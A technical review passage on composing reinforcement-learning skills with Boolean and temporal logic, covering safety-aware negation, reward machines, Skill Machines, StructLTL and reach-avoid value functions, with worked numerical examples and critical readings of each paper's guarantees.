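At a slip probability of 0.5, the advantage in the last row exceeds 2.1, the difference between the final rewards for a wanted and an unwanted goal. The first and last rows contain only five and seven observations, but the trend is also clear in the three rows between them.

The advantage disappeared in the video game, where neural networks stored the values. Both methods had nearly identical returns at every slip probability, and both stayed below the optimum. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof attribute the lack of difference to the simplicity of the five tasks, which contained only one NOT in total. This is plausible, but they didn't test neural networks on formulas with many NOTs, where the difference should show up if they are right.

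### Broken assumptions and changed environments

Nangue Tasse and colleagues wrote in 2020 that breaking all of their assumptions has minimal impact in practice. They tested this in the four-room grid by combining random slips with the near-goal bonus and the task-specific endings, and the composed policies were still optimal or very close to it.

The 2026 experiments agree for small grids and rare slips. But in both sets of experiments, the action that ended a run, staying on a goal, never slipped. An agent that slipped off its route could walk back and still end where it intended, so chance mostly caused delay. Nothing in the rooms resembled chute a, which is valuable only because two different endings are acceptable. Even in these rooms, a slip probability of 0.5 caused a visible loss. The claim is therefore reasonable for navigation with occasional slips, but the chutes show that it doesn't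 hold for stochastic environments in general.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues also expected neural network errors to do far more harm than broken assumptions. The later video game results are compatible with this, since both methods fell short of the optimum even without slips. The results don't show how much of the shortfall at higher slip probabilities came from network errors and how much from broken assumptions.

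Neither paper tested the further assumption that actions have the same effects in the new task as in training. Suppose someone locks the door between the kitchen and the gallery after the delivery robot has learned its way around. In the kitchen, the stored value for reaching the office is still 0.9 clockwise, through the locked door, and 0.729 anticlockwise, so the robot keeps driving into the door. Every formula that sends it through that door fails in the same way, and no combination of the stored values reveals the problem, because they were all learned before the door was locked.

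If the robot keeps learning, it can recover. With the update rule used earlier, each failed attempt lowers the clockwise value by 5%. After five attempts the value is below 0.729, so the robot turns round. It must then correct the outdated values in the other rooms and for the other goals. The goal-set method has an advantage here because it has only two functions to correct.

Repair can be faster if most of the environment has stayed the same. Chai et al. (2025), in *Transfer Q-Learning with Composite MDP Structures*, analyse a method that reuses what two tasks have in common and learns their sparse differences. It still needs new experience in the changed task, so it is not zero-shot.

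A change in what counts as a goal is much easier to handle. If the lobby closes to visitors, the routes stay the same, and an engineer only has to remove the lobby from the list of public rooms.

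## Two meanings of NOT: ending elsewhere and keeping away

In the Boolean task algebra, "NOT purple" means only "do not finish at a purple object". An object in the video game ends the run only if the player stands on it and picks it up. A player told to collect "square AND NOT purple" can therefore walk across a purple circle on the way to a blue square. But a person who says "not purple" may well want the player to avoid purple objects altogether.

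Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2024), in *Run-Time Task Composition with Safety Semantics*, call the first meaning, ending elsewhere, "reachability-only" and the second, keeping away, "safety-aware". Their example is a waste truck that collects from residential and commercial zones and delivers to plants that each handle one or more of trash, recycling and hazardous waste. A truck carrying hazardous waste must keep out of residential zones, so a residential zone is a goal on some trips and forbidden on others.

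The original algebra can forbid driving through residential zones on every trip or on none. An engineer could add "carrying hazardous waste" to the state and apply the ban only when it is true, but each yes-or-no condition doubles the number of states, so ten conditions multiply it by 1,024. The engineer could also train one policy for each pick-up zone and two for each plant, one of which avoids residential zones, which makes 30 policies for 20 pick-up zones and five plants. Leahy and colleagues need six, one for each of the five zone types and one for avoiding residential zones.

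### Three kinds of path and a ladder of penalties

A zone counts as a violation when the truck enters it on the way to somewhere else. It counts once per entry, however long the truck stays inside. Leahy and colleagues define three kinds of path to a correct destination:

- A pure path enters no labelled zone except the destination.
- A minimum-violation path enters as few other zones as possible, and treats them all as equally bad.
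- A prioritised safety path never enters a forbidden zone. Among the routes that satisfy this, it enters the fewest other zones.

To produce these paths, they multiply the cost of an ordinary step repeatedly by a fixed number. With a step cost of 0.1 and a multiplier of 50, the penalties are:

| Event | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Ordinary step | −0.1 |
| Bad step: entering a zone on the way to another | −0.1 × 50 = −5 |
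| Worst step: entering a forbidden zone | −0.1 × 50² = −250 |
| Bad ending: stopping at the chosen destination when the task does not want it | −0.1 × 50² = −250 |
| Worst ending: stopping at a zone other than the chosen destination | −0.1 × 50³ = −12,500 |

The worst ending does the job of the large penalty in the original algebra.

Suppose three routes lead to the right plant. The table shows the total penalty for each route and omits the reward for arriving because it is the same for all three.

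| Route | Steps | Zones entered | Original algebra | Minimum violation | Prioritised safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through town | 12 | 1 residential | 1.2 | 6.1 | 251.1 |
| Ring road | 30 | 2 commercial | 3.0 | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| Bypass | 45 | none | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The original algebra sends the truck through town. Both safety-aware versions send it along the bypass, which is a pure path. If the bypass closes, minimum violation sends the truck through town because that route enters only one zone, while prioritised safety sends it round the ring road.

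The multiplier has to exceed the length of the longest detour the truck may need. If the bypass took 70 steps, its cost would be 7.0, and the truck would drive through town at a cost of 6.1 even though a pure path exists. With a multiplier of 80, entering a zone has a cost of 8, so the truck would take the bypass again. The same reasoning applies to forbidden zones, the next level up. A route of at most 50 steps can enter at most 50 ordinary zones, and their combined cost is no more than the cost of entering one forbidden zone.

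Leahy and colleagues therefore consider, for every pair of places and every kind of zone, the shortest route that enters as few of those zones as possible. The multiplier must be at least the length of the longest such route. An agent that is still learning its environment doesn't know that length, so the engineer has to estimate it or choose a very large multiplier, which slows training. In practice, a smaller multiplier than the proof requires is often enough.

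The calculation also assumes that every action has a fixed result. *ROSARL* (2023) examines how large a penalty must be to minimise the probability of reaching unsafe states. When results are random, the required penalty depends on both distance and how well the agent can control where it goes.

The original rewards could make a nearby wrong object worth more than a distant right one, and the ladder fixes this. A wrong ending carries a penalty of 250, so the agent always does better with a right ending if it can reach one without entering a forbidden zone.

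If every route to the right plant crosses forbidden zones, the outcome depends on how many the truck must cross. Crossing two carries a penalty of 500, so a truck that can stop at a wrong plant for a penalty of 250 will give up the delivery. Crossing one carries the same penalty as stopping at a wrong plant, so the truck's choice depends on the reward for arriving and the length of the journey. An engineer who wants a firm priority in that case needs to add another penalty level.

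### Which operators keep their guarantees

Leahy and colleagues apply the original operators to values learned with these penalties. Their theorems assume deterministic actions and perfectly learned values, and for AND they also assume that some destination satisfies both tasks.

| Operator | Minimum violation | Prioritised safety |
|---|---|---|
| OR | larger value | larger value |
| AND | smaller value | smaller value, with an extra assumption about avoidance skills |
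| NOT | universal + empty − task | no formula, so each negated task needs its own training |

The formula for NOT works under minimum violation because a task and its negation have the same penalties along the way and differ only in the final reward. The empty task must now use the bad ending's −250 as its final reward. The universal and empty tasks would be enough to reconstruct all the others, by the same argument that Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof use for the original algebra.

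This also means that under minimum violation, NOT still applies only to where the truck ends up and has no separate effect on its route. In every task, a general rule makes the truck avoid zones it isn't heading for, whether or not they appear in the formula. If "plant" and "plant AND NOT residential" select the same plant, the truck takes the same road for both, and that road may run through a residential zone if it enters the fewest zones overall.

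Only prioritised safety uses NOT in its everyday sense of keeping away. Its "not-residential" skill has a penalty of 250 for entering a residential zone, but its "residential" skill does not. The two skills therefore no longer have the same penalties along the way, and the formula fails. An engineer can still use any Boolean expression after rewriting it so that each NOT applies directly to a base task. For example, "NOT (residential OR commercial)" becomes "not-residential AND not-commercial".

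### Why two avoidance skills can send the truck back and forth

That last formula can fail, even if the truck has learned both skills perfectly. Suppose three roads lead from a junction to the plant, and each crosses a different zone some way down the road. The roads through the residential and commercial zones take 10 steps each, and the road through the recycling zone takes 30.

"Not-residential" favours the commercial road, at a cost of 9 × 0.1 + 5 = 5.9. "Not-commercial" favours the residential road, also at 5.9. The recycling road costs 7.9 and is the only one that satisfies both. Taking the smaller value for AND means taking the larger penalty:

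| Position and move | "Not-residential" | "Not-commercial" | Larger penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, residential road | 6.1 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| Junction, commercial road | 5.9 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Junction, recycling road | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| One step down the recycling road, go on | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| One step down the recycling road, turn back | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The figure of 6.1 for the recycling road is based on the truck taking one step, turning round and using the best road for one skill instead, which adds 0.2 to 5.9. But the best road is different for each skill. One step down any of the roads, turning back looks better than going on, so the truck returns to the junction and starts again. Leahy and colleagues call this "chattering". Extended values are separate for each destination, but they record only the best route there for one skill, and here the best route for both skills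 together is not the best for either one.

They propose two assumptions to prevent it. The first is that a formula uses only one avoidance skill at a time. That skill may itself be compound, such as "neither residential nor commercial", but the agent must train on it in advance. The agent would then give the residential and commercial roads a penalty of about 251 and take the recycling road. Combining one avoidance skill with an ordinary one is safe because, for the same wanted destination, the avoidance skill's penalties are never smaller than the ordinary skill's, so the AND always follows the avoidance skill's route.

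The second possibility is to store more routes. The agent learns extra values in which certain zones carry a lighter penalty, so it also stores routes that no single skill would take. The table grows by a factor of k, the number of sets of permitted zones. Covering every set would make k 2 to the power of the number of goals, or 256 for the eight goal states in the truck example. Under either assumption, the proof for prioritised safety also requires a path that avoids all forbidden zones. If there isn't one, the agent may still loop.

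Leahy and colleagues showed the problem by using the task "A AND B AND NOT C AND NOT D" on two almost identical grids. In the first grid, every state had a pure path and no version had trouble. In the second, an extra obstacle labelled E left some states without one. The minimum-violation version went through D although the formula negated it, and the version with two separate avoidance skills looped. The version with a single skill trained on "neither C nor D" went through E as intended. They chose the second grid to cause trouble, and separate skills worked in several other grid examples. How often loops would occur in practice is unknown.

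### Continuous actions

A robot's action may be a push of any strength in any direction, so the agent can't compare the values of all possible actions. Instead, each skill has a second network that outputs one push for each destination. The agent compares each skill's value for its own push, then uses the push with the lower value for AND or the higher value for OR. This works under minimum violation because AND and OR always return one of their inputs, and the agent already has the best push for each input.

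NOT adds two value functions and subtracts a third, and the agent has no network trained to output the best push for the combined function. Leahy and colleagues therefore train a separate skill for every negated task, even under minimum violation. If the learned values were perfect, this extra training would be unnecessary, because the best push towards a given destination would be the same for a task and its negation. In practice, separately trained networks have different errors, so they may output different pushes.

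Robots that follow instructions in words don't automatically learn to handle negation either. In *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (2026), a robot model further trained only on affirmative examples succeeded at 92.77% of ordinary tasks but only 2.60% of negated ones. Adding negated examples raised success on negated tasks to 88.60%. The NegaAlign method reached 88.45% without those examples, so negation needs some kind of training but not necessarily its own demonstrations.

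Another approach for continuous actions treats each obstacle as a constraint. In *Composable Model-Free RL for Navigation with Input-Affine Systems* (2026), a robot learns one value function for its goal and one for each obstacle. While moving, it solves a small optimisation problem to find a movement that makes progress and satisfies every constraint. A new obstacle adds just one constraint. However, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that a state that is safe for each of two obstacles separately may be unsafe for both together, because the manoeuvres needed to avoid them can conflict.

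### What the experiments measured

Leahy and colleagues demonstrated their method in three environments:

| Environment | Actions | How the agent obtained its skills |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with labelled zones | 5 | exact calculation |
| Video game with coloured shapes, seen as images | 4 | neural network, up to about 4 million steps in stages |
| Physics simulation with distance readings | force in two dimensions | neural networks, up to 5 million steps |

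In the video game, the penalties made it harder for training to converge, partly because early attempts earned very negative rewards. The agent therefore learned to reach objects before the penalties were introduced. A final stage used closely spaced objects, because randomly placed ones were usually too far apart to get in the way. In the physics simulation, the last million steps used the same fixed layout as the demonstration.

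The results are pictures of individual paths. In one, the agent collects a square while avoiding purple objects, and in another it heads for a blue sphere and avoids the other goals. For the two environments with neural networks, Leahy and colleagues chose the best policies from four random seeds. They don't report success rates or how often an agent entered a zone it should have avoided. They estimated the training needed to cover all combinations by multiplying the number of skills by the training time for one. By this estimate, composition needs far less training than learning each combination separately, even if the agent learns every possible avoidance skill. The support for exact values therefore comes mainly from the theorems. The pictures show that neural networks can produce the intended behaviour, but not how reliably they do so.

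In a follow-up, *Comp-LTL* (Bergeron, Serlin and Leahy, 2024) used minimum-violation skills as steps in longer plans and counted the unwanted objects collected over four instructions. The agent collected none. With skills from the original algebra, the same planner collected one. It also failed an instruction to collect something blue and avoid squares, collecting a purple circle instead. Minimum-violation skills took 32% longer to train on average. A difference of one object over four instructions is too small to support a general safety claim.

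### Safe-Comp: a direct and a safe version of each skill

*Safe and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Logical Policy Composition* (Chen, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2026) separates the two meanings of NOT in the instruction itself. A basic task in its system, Safe-Comp, has the form "stay in region r until you reach region g". A NOT in the first part restricts the route, and a NOT in the second part restricts where the agent ends.

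The agent learns two versions of each skill. The direct version is rewarded for reaching the goal and has no penalties, so it takes the shortest route. The safe version is also penalised for entering other labelled regions on the way, including regions that the current task permits. Safe-Comp then runs the direct version from each state in the simulator. If the next move would break the "stay in" condition or begin a loop, Safe-Comp substitutes the safe version's values at that point and chooses again.

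Chen and colleagues tested this in a maze of nine rooms, where the agent had to reach the top-right region without entering the top-left one. From one starting point, the shortest permitted route took 25 steps. The safe version took 30 and the combination took 28.

Safe-Comp uses the larger value for OR but has its own rules for AND, where it adds the two values, and NOT, where it takes the largest value among all the other goals. Both of these rules work on values for whole labels, such as "staffed", whereas the original algebra has a separate value for every ending. The rules can therefore fail when labels overlap.

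At the junction in the delivery robot's second building, for example, the sum for "staffed AND public" is 1.8 going east and 1.62 going west, so the robot again goes east, away from the office it needs.

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a more extreme failure caused by adding values. An agent can stay put or achieve either of two goals, and each value function assumes that its own goal comes next. With equal rewards and a discount factor above 0.5, staying put has the highest summed value, so the agent never pursues either goal.

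The rule for NOT has a similar gap. If the labels are "purple", "blue", "square" and "circle", then "NOT purple" includes going to the nearest square, which may be purple. Chen and colleagues tested AND and OR on a map with three overlapping regions, where the agent's routes led to the right places, but report no such test for NOT.

Their other experiments used an automaton to plan longer tasks, such as fetching coffee and mail in either order and then going to the office. In the nine rooms, the planner chose the shorter of two permitted routes, which took 37 steps, at least 20 fewer than the other. Like Leahy and colleagues, they report only example paths, without success rates or counts of violations.

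### Are the safety rules "never violated"?

Chen and colleagues write in their abstract that safety rules are "never violated". In the body of the paper, they make a weaker claim, that the combination is safe whenever the safe version is itself safe and has no dead ends or loops. They also assume a simulator for training, an environment that never changes, deterministic actions, and propositions that correspond to fixed regions.

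Even when all these assumptions hold, the safe version can fail to meet its condition. It is trained with a penalty for violations, but Chen and colleagues give no rule for the size of that penalty, and nothing like the multiplier ensures that a long detour remains worthwhile. Composed tasks add another risk, because Safe-Comp combines safe versions with the same sum, and two of them may prefer different routes.

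The timing of the switch matters too. Safe-Comp changes to the safe version only when the very next move would break the rule. That is early enough in a grid where the agent can always step back. But if the direct version has driven the waste truck down a one-way street that leads only into a residential zone, no safe move remains when the switch comes. *RECREG* (2026) instead lets its task policy act only in states from which a backup policy can still keep the probability of a violation within a set limit.

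Chen and colleagues acknowledge another exception, which is regions that touch or overlap. The safe version learns either to move through unlabelled space or to stay within a connected group of labelled regions. It never learns to reach one part of such a group while avoiding another, so they advise engineers to keep regions to reach apart from regions to avoid. This would not always be possible for the waste truck, because a plant may be next to a residential zone.

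In a small deterministic grid, an engineer can answer the question for a given task by running the finished policy from every starting state and checking each path. With continuous positions or images, there are too many states to check this way, so the claim depends on a learned safe version that nobody has checked in every state.

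## Rules about the whole course of events: temporal logic and automata

Safe-Comp's instructions, such as "stay in region r until you reach region g", are true or false of a path rather than a single state, so they need temporal logic. An agent following one must also keep track of what has happened so far, which many methods do with an automaton.

### "Always", "eventually" and "until"

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, keeps AND, OR and NOT and adds operators for time:

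| Operator | True of a path when |
|---|---|
| next p | p is true one step later |
| eventually p | p is true now or at some later step |
| always p | p is true now and at every later step |
| p until q | q becomes true at some step, and p is true at every step before it |

"Eventually q" is short for "true until q", and "always p" is short for "NOT eventually NOT p".

Small differences in wording change what the delivery robot may do. "NOT gallery until office" lets it enter the gallery once it has been to the office, but "eventually office AND always NOT gallery" never lets it in. "Always eventually lobby" sends it back to the lobby again and again, while "eventually always lobby" lets it wander at first but requires it to stay in the lobby from some point on. For the person who wanted both the blue square and the purple circle, "eventually blue square AND eventually purple circle" allows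 the agent to collect them at different times.

### From a formula to an automaton

Take the instruction "fetch coffee or mail, then go to the office, never touching the decorations". In LTL it becomes:

eventually ((coffee OR mail) AND next (eventually office)) AND always NOT decoration

Standard software can translate such a formula into an automaton. If the run ends on delivery, four memory states are enough:

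| Memory state | Labels that change it | New memory state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty-handed | (coffee OR mail) AND NOT decoration | Carrying | 0 |
| Empty-handed | decoration | Failed | 0 |
| Carrying | office AND NOT decoration | Delivered | 1 |
| Carrying | decoration | Failed | 0 |

All other labels leave the memory state unchanged. Suppose the robot passes through the office, picks up mail, drives past the coffee machine and returns to the office. The first office visit has no effect because the robot is not carrying anything yet. Picking up the mail changes the memory state to "carrying", passing the coffee machine leaves it there, and the second office visit completes the task.

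With the reward column, the automaton is a reward machine of the kind that Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced. The reward depends on the past, but only through the memory state. An agent that learns a value for each pair of environment state and memory state can therefore use ordinary Q-learning. For the coffee delivery in the ring of six rooms, where the gallery is off limits, the mailroom has these Q-values with a discount of 0.9:

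| Memory state | Clockwise, to the kitchen | Anticlockwise, to the storeroom |
|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | 0.656 | 0.531 |
| Carrying coffee | 0.656 | 0.81 |

An agent can also learn about several memory states from one move. When the robot enters the office without coffee, it receives no reward. The reward machine specifies that the same move with coffee would give a reward of 1, so the agent can update its entries for both memory states.

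The number of memory states can grow quickly. To collect items in any order, the robot has to remember which ones it has, which takes four states for two items and 1,024 for ten. Tasks that never end, such as a patrol, need another way to define success. A Büchi automaton accepts an endless path if the path passes through certain memory states infinitely often.

### Skill Machines: a composed skill for every memory state

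Q-learning on these pairs solves one formula at a time, and a new formula means new training. Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues (2022), in *Skill Machines*, avoid this by giving each memory state a skill composed from skills the agent already has. The agent first learns an extended value function for every proposition, such as "coffee" or "office". For a new formula, it then works as follows:

1. Software translates the formula into a reward machine.
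2. The agent calculates the value of each transition from the reward machine alone. With a discount of 0.9, "office" is worth 1 in the state "carrying", "coffee OR mail" is worth 0.9 in the state "empty-handed", and "decoration" is worth 0 in both.
3. In each memory state, it selects the transition with the highest value as its target and treats every transition worth 0 as forbidden.
4. It composes the matching skill with the max, min and NOT rules of the Boolean task algebra.

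The result is "(coffee OR mail) AND NOT decoration" while the robot is empty-handed, and "office AND NOT decoration" while it is carrying something.

In the original algebra, this NOT would apply only to the place where the robot ends. To fix this, Nangue Tasse and colleagues add a yes-or-no record to the agent's state for every proposition that may serve as a constraint, showing whether it has changed since the current stage began. "At the office, decorations untouched" and "at the office, a decoration touched" are then different endings, and the agent has learned a separate route to each. Excluding the second ending keeps the robot away from the decorations on the way. Because each ending specifies which constraints the robot has broken, two avoidance skills can't lead to the kind of conflict over routes that sent Leahy and colleagues' truck back and forth. But every record doubles the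 number of states, so the five constraints in the video game multiply it by 32.

The paper has two theorems. The first shows that for any reward machine, some choice of composed skills gives an optimal policy, but not how to find it. The second guarantees that an agent following the procedure above completes the task, though not necessarily by the best route. It assumes that actions have fixed results, that the values are exact, and that the agent can achieve every transition in the reward machine from every state of the environment.

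In an office grid with 120 cells, the agent spent 100,000 steps learning 11 skills and then received four tasks. The hardest was to deliver mail until none was left, then deliver coffee while people were in the office, and then patrol four rooms, all without breaking a decoration. Ordinary Q-learning failed completely on this task within 400,000 steps. The composed skills performed near-optimally with no further training. Q-learning that started from the composed skills reached the best results, and sooner than the other methods.

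In the video game, where neural networks stored the values, the composed policies were close to optimal on average. They sometimes failed on two tasks with difficult constraints, because small errors in the skills added up over the stages. For a simulated robot with continuous movement, the evidence consists of example paths.

### Why the best next step can spoil the whole task

The skill for "coffee" treats all coffee machines as equally good and takes the robot to the nearest one. Suppose one machine is 3 moves away but 20 moves from the office, and another is 5 moves away and only 2 from the office. The robot goes to the nearer machine and needs 23 moves in total instead of 7, even though each stage is as short as possible. Q-learning on pairs of environment state and memory state would find the shorter trip, because it learns what each coffee machine is worth to a robot that still has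 to reach the office.

Sometimes the nearest choice makes the task impossible. Nangue Tasse and colleagues made one of the coffee machines in the office grid a trap that the agent could never leave, which breaks the assumption behind their guarantee. When the agent started near the trap, the composed policy led it inside and it failed the task. A standard hierarchical method, which also chose the nearest coffee, performed the same. Further Q-learning found the optimal policy.

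In a second experiment, an agent that planned on the reward machine alone failed from every starting point. The formula was "eventually office AND (NOT office until coffee)". A cell with both coffee and the office would complete this task in one transition, so that transition is worth 1, while coffee alone is worth 0.9. The agent therefore chose "coffee AND office" as its target even though the grid has no such cell, because the reward machine contains no information about the building's layout.

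### One policy trained on many formulas

Another way to handle new formulas is to train a single neural network that receives the task as an input. Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, call their version StructLTL. It translates the formula into a Büchi automaton and lists the routes through the automaton that satisfy the formula. Each route becomes a sequence of steps, and each step consists of a Boolean formula to make true and another to avoid. For the coffee-or-mail task, the sequence is:

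1. Reach "(coffee OR mail) AND NOT decoration" and avoid "decoration".
2. Reach "office AND NOT decoration" and avoid "decoration".

Short formulas matter because the number of label combinations doubles with each proposition. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025), which describes a competing method, GenZ-LTL, notes that a straightforward encoding of one step needs a bit for every proposition and another for every combination of propositions. With ten propositions, that is 1,034 bits. StructLTL instead uses a standard algorithm from circuit design to find the shortest equivalent formula. For example, it reduces the combinations "a", "a and b", "a and d" and "a, b and d" to "a AND NOT c".

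The network learns a list of numbers for each proposition. To represent AND, it adds the lists and transforms the sum, then does the same for OR. Since addition ignores order, "A AND B" and "B AND A" get the same representation. Addition would count a repeated term twice, but the shortened formulas contain no repeats. An attention component lets later steps influence how the network handles the current one, which can help when the nearest room with coffee locks behind the robot.

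During training, the agent receives random sequences of up to two steps. It gets a reward of 1 for completing the sequence and −1 for making a forbidden formula true. When it later receives a new formula, it uses its learned value function to choose the sequence it is most likely to complete. It chooses again whenever the automaton changes state.

Jackermeier and colleagues compared StructLTL with three earlier methods. LTL2Action encodes the written formula directly, DeepLTL uses sequences of label combinations without turning them into formulas, and GenZ-LTL pursues one step at a time. They tested each method in two simulated environments. In one, a robot moves between coloured zones, and all green zones disappear when it first enters a purple one. In the other, a robot carries crates and vases around a warehouse. The table shows average success rates over ten training runs for five of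 the 18 tasks with a definite end.

| Task | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zones, task 1 | 18% | 87% | 92% | 93% |
| Zones, task 6 (needs looking ahead) | 28% | 88% | 49% | 94% |
| Zones, task 8 (needs looking ahead) | 35% | 78% | 51% | 92% |
| Warehouse, task 12 | 36% | 88% | 93% | 80% |
| Warehouse, task 15 (carry a crate to region B without putting it down) | 41% | 67% | 6% | 95% |

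GenZ-LTL's results on tasks 6 and 8 show the drawback of looking at one step at a time. It does about as well as StructLTL when the order of the zones doesn't matter, but fails about half the time when an early visit to purple removes a green zone it needs later. But a hand-designed simplification of the robot's observations in the zones let GenZ-LTL finish task 1 in 179 steps on average, compared with 222 for StructLTL. That simplification doesn't work in the warehouse, so the table's warehouse results are for a version without it.

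StructLTL succeeded more than 90% of the time on 15 of the 18 tasks. After training on conjunctions of at most two propositions, its success rates on six tasks with conjunctions of three ranged from 77% to 97%, compared with 4% to 78% for DeepLTL.

Skill Machines guarantees success for any formula if its assumptions hold, but it ignores later stages when choosing the current step. StructLTL can take later stages into account, but no theorem supports its results. Its success rates are averages over the formulas that the researchers tried, so an engineer would have to measure the success rate again for a new formula.

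### Robustness scores along a path

An automaton records only whether each proposition is true, whereas a robustness score also measures by how much. Once each proposition has a score, the score of a whole formula follows from these rules:

- NOT p is minus the score of p.
- AND takes the smaller score, and OR takes the larger.
- "Eventually p" takes the highest score of p at any step, and "always p" takes the lowest.
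- For "p until q", take the score of q at each step and the lowest score of p before that step, and keep the smaller. The highest of these results is the score of the formula.

In this example, a robot enters an office and then drifts towards a vase. The scores are in metres.

| Step | How far inside the office | Distance from the vase beyond the required gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 3 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
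| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 |

"Eventually office" scores 2 and "always clear of the vase" scores −1, so their AND scores −1. "Clear of the vase until office" scores 0.5, because the robot passed the vase with half a metre to spare and the later drift doesn't count.

An agent can learn to maximise such a score directly. Ordinary Q-learning adds up rewards, but here the agent needs the highest or lowest number along a path. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, used an equation for "stay safe until you reach the goal" that replaces the sum with minima and maxima:

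V(s) = min( max( r(s), highest V available in the next state ), q(s) )

Here r is the score for being at the goal and q is the score for being safe. The equation takes the better of being at the goal already and carrying on, then caps the result at the robot's current safety score. Working backwards along the path in the table gives −1 at step 3, 2 at step 2, and 0.5 at steps 1 and 0, which matches the score for "until".

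The equation has a drawback: it can have many solutions. In a state that the agent can never leave, for example, every value between r and q satisfies it if r is lower than q. Hsu and colleagues therefore learn from a discounted version, which has only one solution:

V(s) = (1 − γ) × min( r(s), q(s) ) + γ × (the right-hand side above)

They prove that this solution approaches the true value as γ approaches 1. In a test with a simulated particle, they also trained agents to minimise an ordinary sum of costs. They describe such sums as "only proxies" for the property the system must satisfy, because the right costs depend on the layout of the environment.

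### Splitting "reach and always avoid" into linked equations

An "until" formula requires the vase to stay intact only until the robot arrives. For an F-16 that has to enter a certain airspace and not crash afterwards, the right formula is "eventually goal AND always safe". Learning the two values separately and taking the smaller fails for the same reason that AND failed for separately learned skills.

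Suppose the office floor in the example slopes, so that a robot that enters always rolls towards the vase. The best score for "eventually office" is 2, and the best score for "always clear" is 3, which the robot gets by staying where it started. The smaller of these is 2, but no single path scores above −1 on the two combined.

Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, prove that two linked problems give the exact answer:

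1. Find V_avoid(s), the best "always safe" score available from each state, ignoring the goal.
2. Replace the goal score r(s) with min( r(s), V_avoid(s) ), and solve the "until" problem with this new score.

A goal now counts only to the extent that the agent can stay safe after reaching it. On the sloping floor, V_avoid is −1 inside the office, so the office's score falls from 2 to −1. If the robot can stop, V_avoid is 2 there and the score stays at 2.

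A similar rule covers "eventually goal 1 AND eventually goal 2". Reaching goal 1 counts only to the extent that the agent can still reach goal 2 from there, and vice versa:

new score = max( min( r₁, V₂ ), min( r₂, V₁ ) )

V₁ and V₂ are the best scores for reaching each goal alone.

The agent also needs memory. If it stands in the middle of a corridor with a goal at each end, a fixed policy based only on its position always sends it the same way, so it never reaches the other goal. Sharpless and colleagues add two numbers to the state, which for "reach and always avoid" are the best goal score and the worst safety score so far. They prove that no further information about the past could improve the best policy.

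The algorithm learns the linked values at the same time. It had the highest or second-highest success rate on every task when compared with ten other methods on simulated robots and an aircraft, with 1,000 runs per test. Most of the other methods often achieved one of the two objectives but rarely both.

The exact split works only when actions have fixed results. When results depend on chance, it fails for the same reason that taking the larger value failed at the parcel chutes. Sharpless and colleagues use an approximation, which they tested by adding random noise to a running robot's movements. When the robot had to reach two goals, the method continued to do much better than the others. For "reach and always avoid", it did best at all but the strongest noise level, where every method did equally badly. These comparisons use the best of three training runs, so they don't show how reliably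 the method achieves these results.

### From two objectives to long formulas

*Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control* (Sharpless, So and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to formulas with many parts. Its most useful rule lets the agent replace everything after an "until" with one number per state, the value of the remaining task from that state. In the office grid, a coffee machine would then count only to the extent that the robot could still reach the office from it. A robot using this rule would avoid the trap, but it might still take the long detour because these values measure how well it satisfies the formula, not how soon.

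OR is again exact, because the agent takes the larger value. AND generally gives only an upper limit, so Sharpless and colleagues first rewrite the formula. "Visit all the targets" becomes "visit any one of them from which you can still visit the rest". They repeat this step for the rest until one target remains. For N targets in any order, this produces 2^N − 1 linked values, or 1,023 for ten targets. A fixed order needs only one value per target. In a simple simulation, an agent using their algorithm reliably visited up to 128 targets in a fixed order while avoiding buildings, and the algorithm consistently beat the other methods as the sequence grew.

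In another test, on real robots, a drone and a four-legged robot had to herd three other drones through a narrow gap and keep them at a target without collisions. The herding drone learned to fetch the herd while the slower four-legged robot waited beyond the gap and later stopped the herd from spreading out.

Engineers often want a guarantee that holds even when disturbances, such as wind, work against the agent. *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions* (Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert, 2026) proves that both two-part splits remain exact under such disturbances, but that another natural split, by the order in which goals are reached, does not. Without disturbances, the value of reaching two goals in either order is the better of the values for "goal 1, then goal 2" and "goal 2, then goal 1". But suppose the wind always carries the agent through both goals and determines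 which comes first. The agent can't guarantee either order, so evaluating the two orders separately would wrongly predict failure.

Hirsch and colleagues apply their results to drug doses, where "until" would be the wrong operator. Total exposure to a drug may reach the level needed for treatment while the drug is still building up in the kidneys, so its concentration there can become toxic after the goal is reached.

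### Perfect values and a task postponed for ever

An agent with perfect values may still not act on them. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an environment that has only two states, 0 and 1. The agent starts in state 0 and chooses the next state at every step. The task is "eventually state 1", and state 1 scores 1 while state 0 scores 0.

| Action in state 0 | Best score still available afterwards |
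|---|---|
| Go to state 1 | 1 |
| Stay in state 0 | 1 |

Both values are correct, because an agent that stays can still go to state 1 at the next step. An agent that picks an action with the highest value may therefore stay, and it then faces the same tie at the next step. If it always stays, it never reaches state 1 and scores 0, although the best available score was 1 at every step.

Discounting breaks the tie in this example. With γ = 0.99, going to state 1 is worth 0.99 and staying is worth about 0.98, so the agent goes at once. But the gap shrinks as γ approaches 1, where the discounted values become accurate. With γ = 0.999 the gap is only 0.001, and a neural network's error can easily exceed that.

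A method by So and colleagues removes the tie without discounting. For each state, it finds the shortest time limit that still allows the best score, and the agent acts as if that limit applied. From state 0, the shortest limit is one step. With one step left, going to state 1 scores 1 and staying scores 0, so the agent goes.

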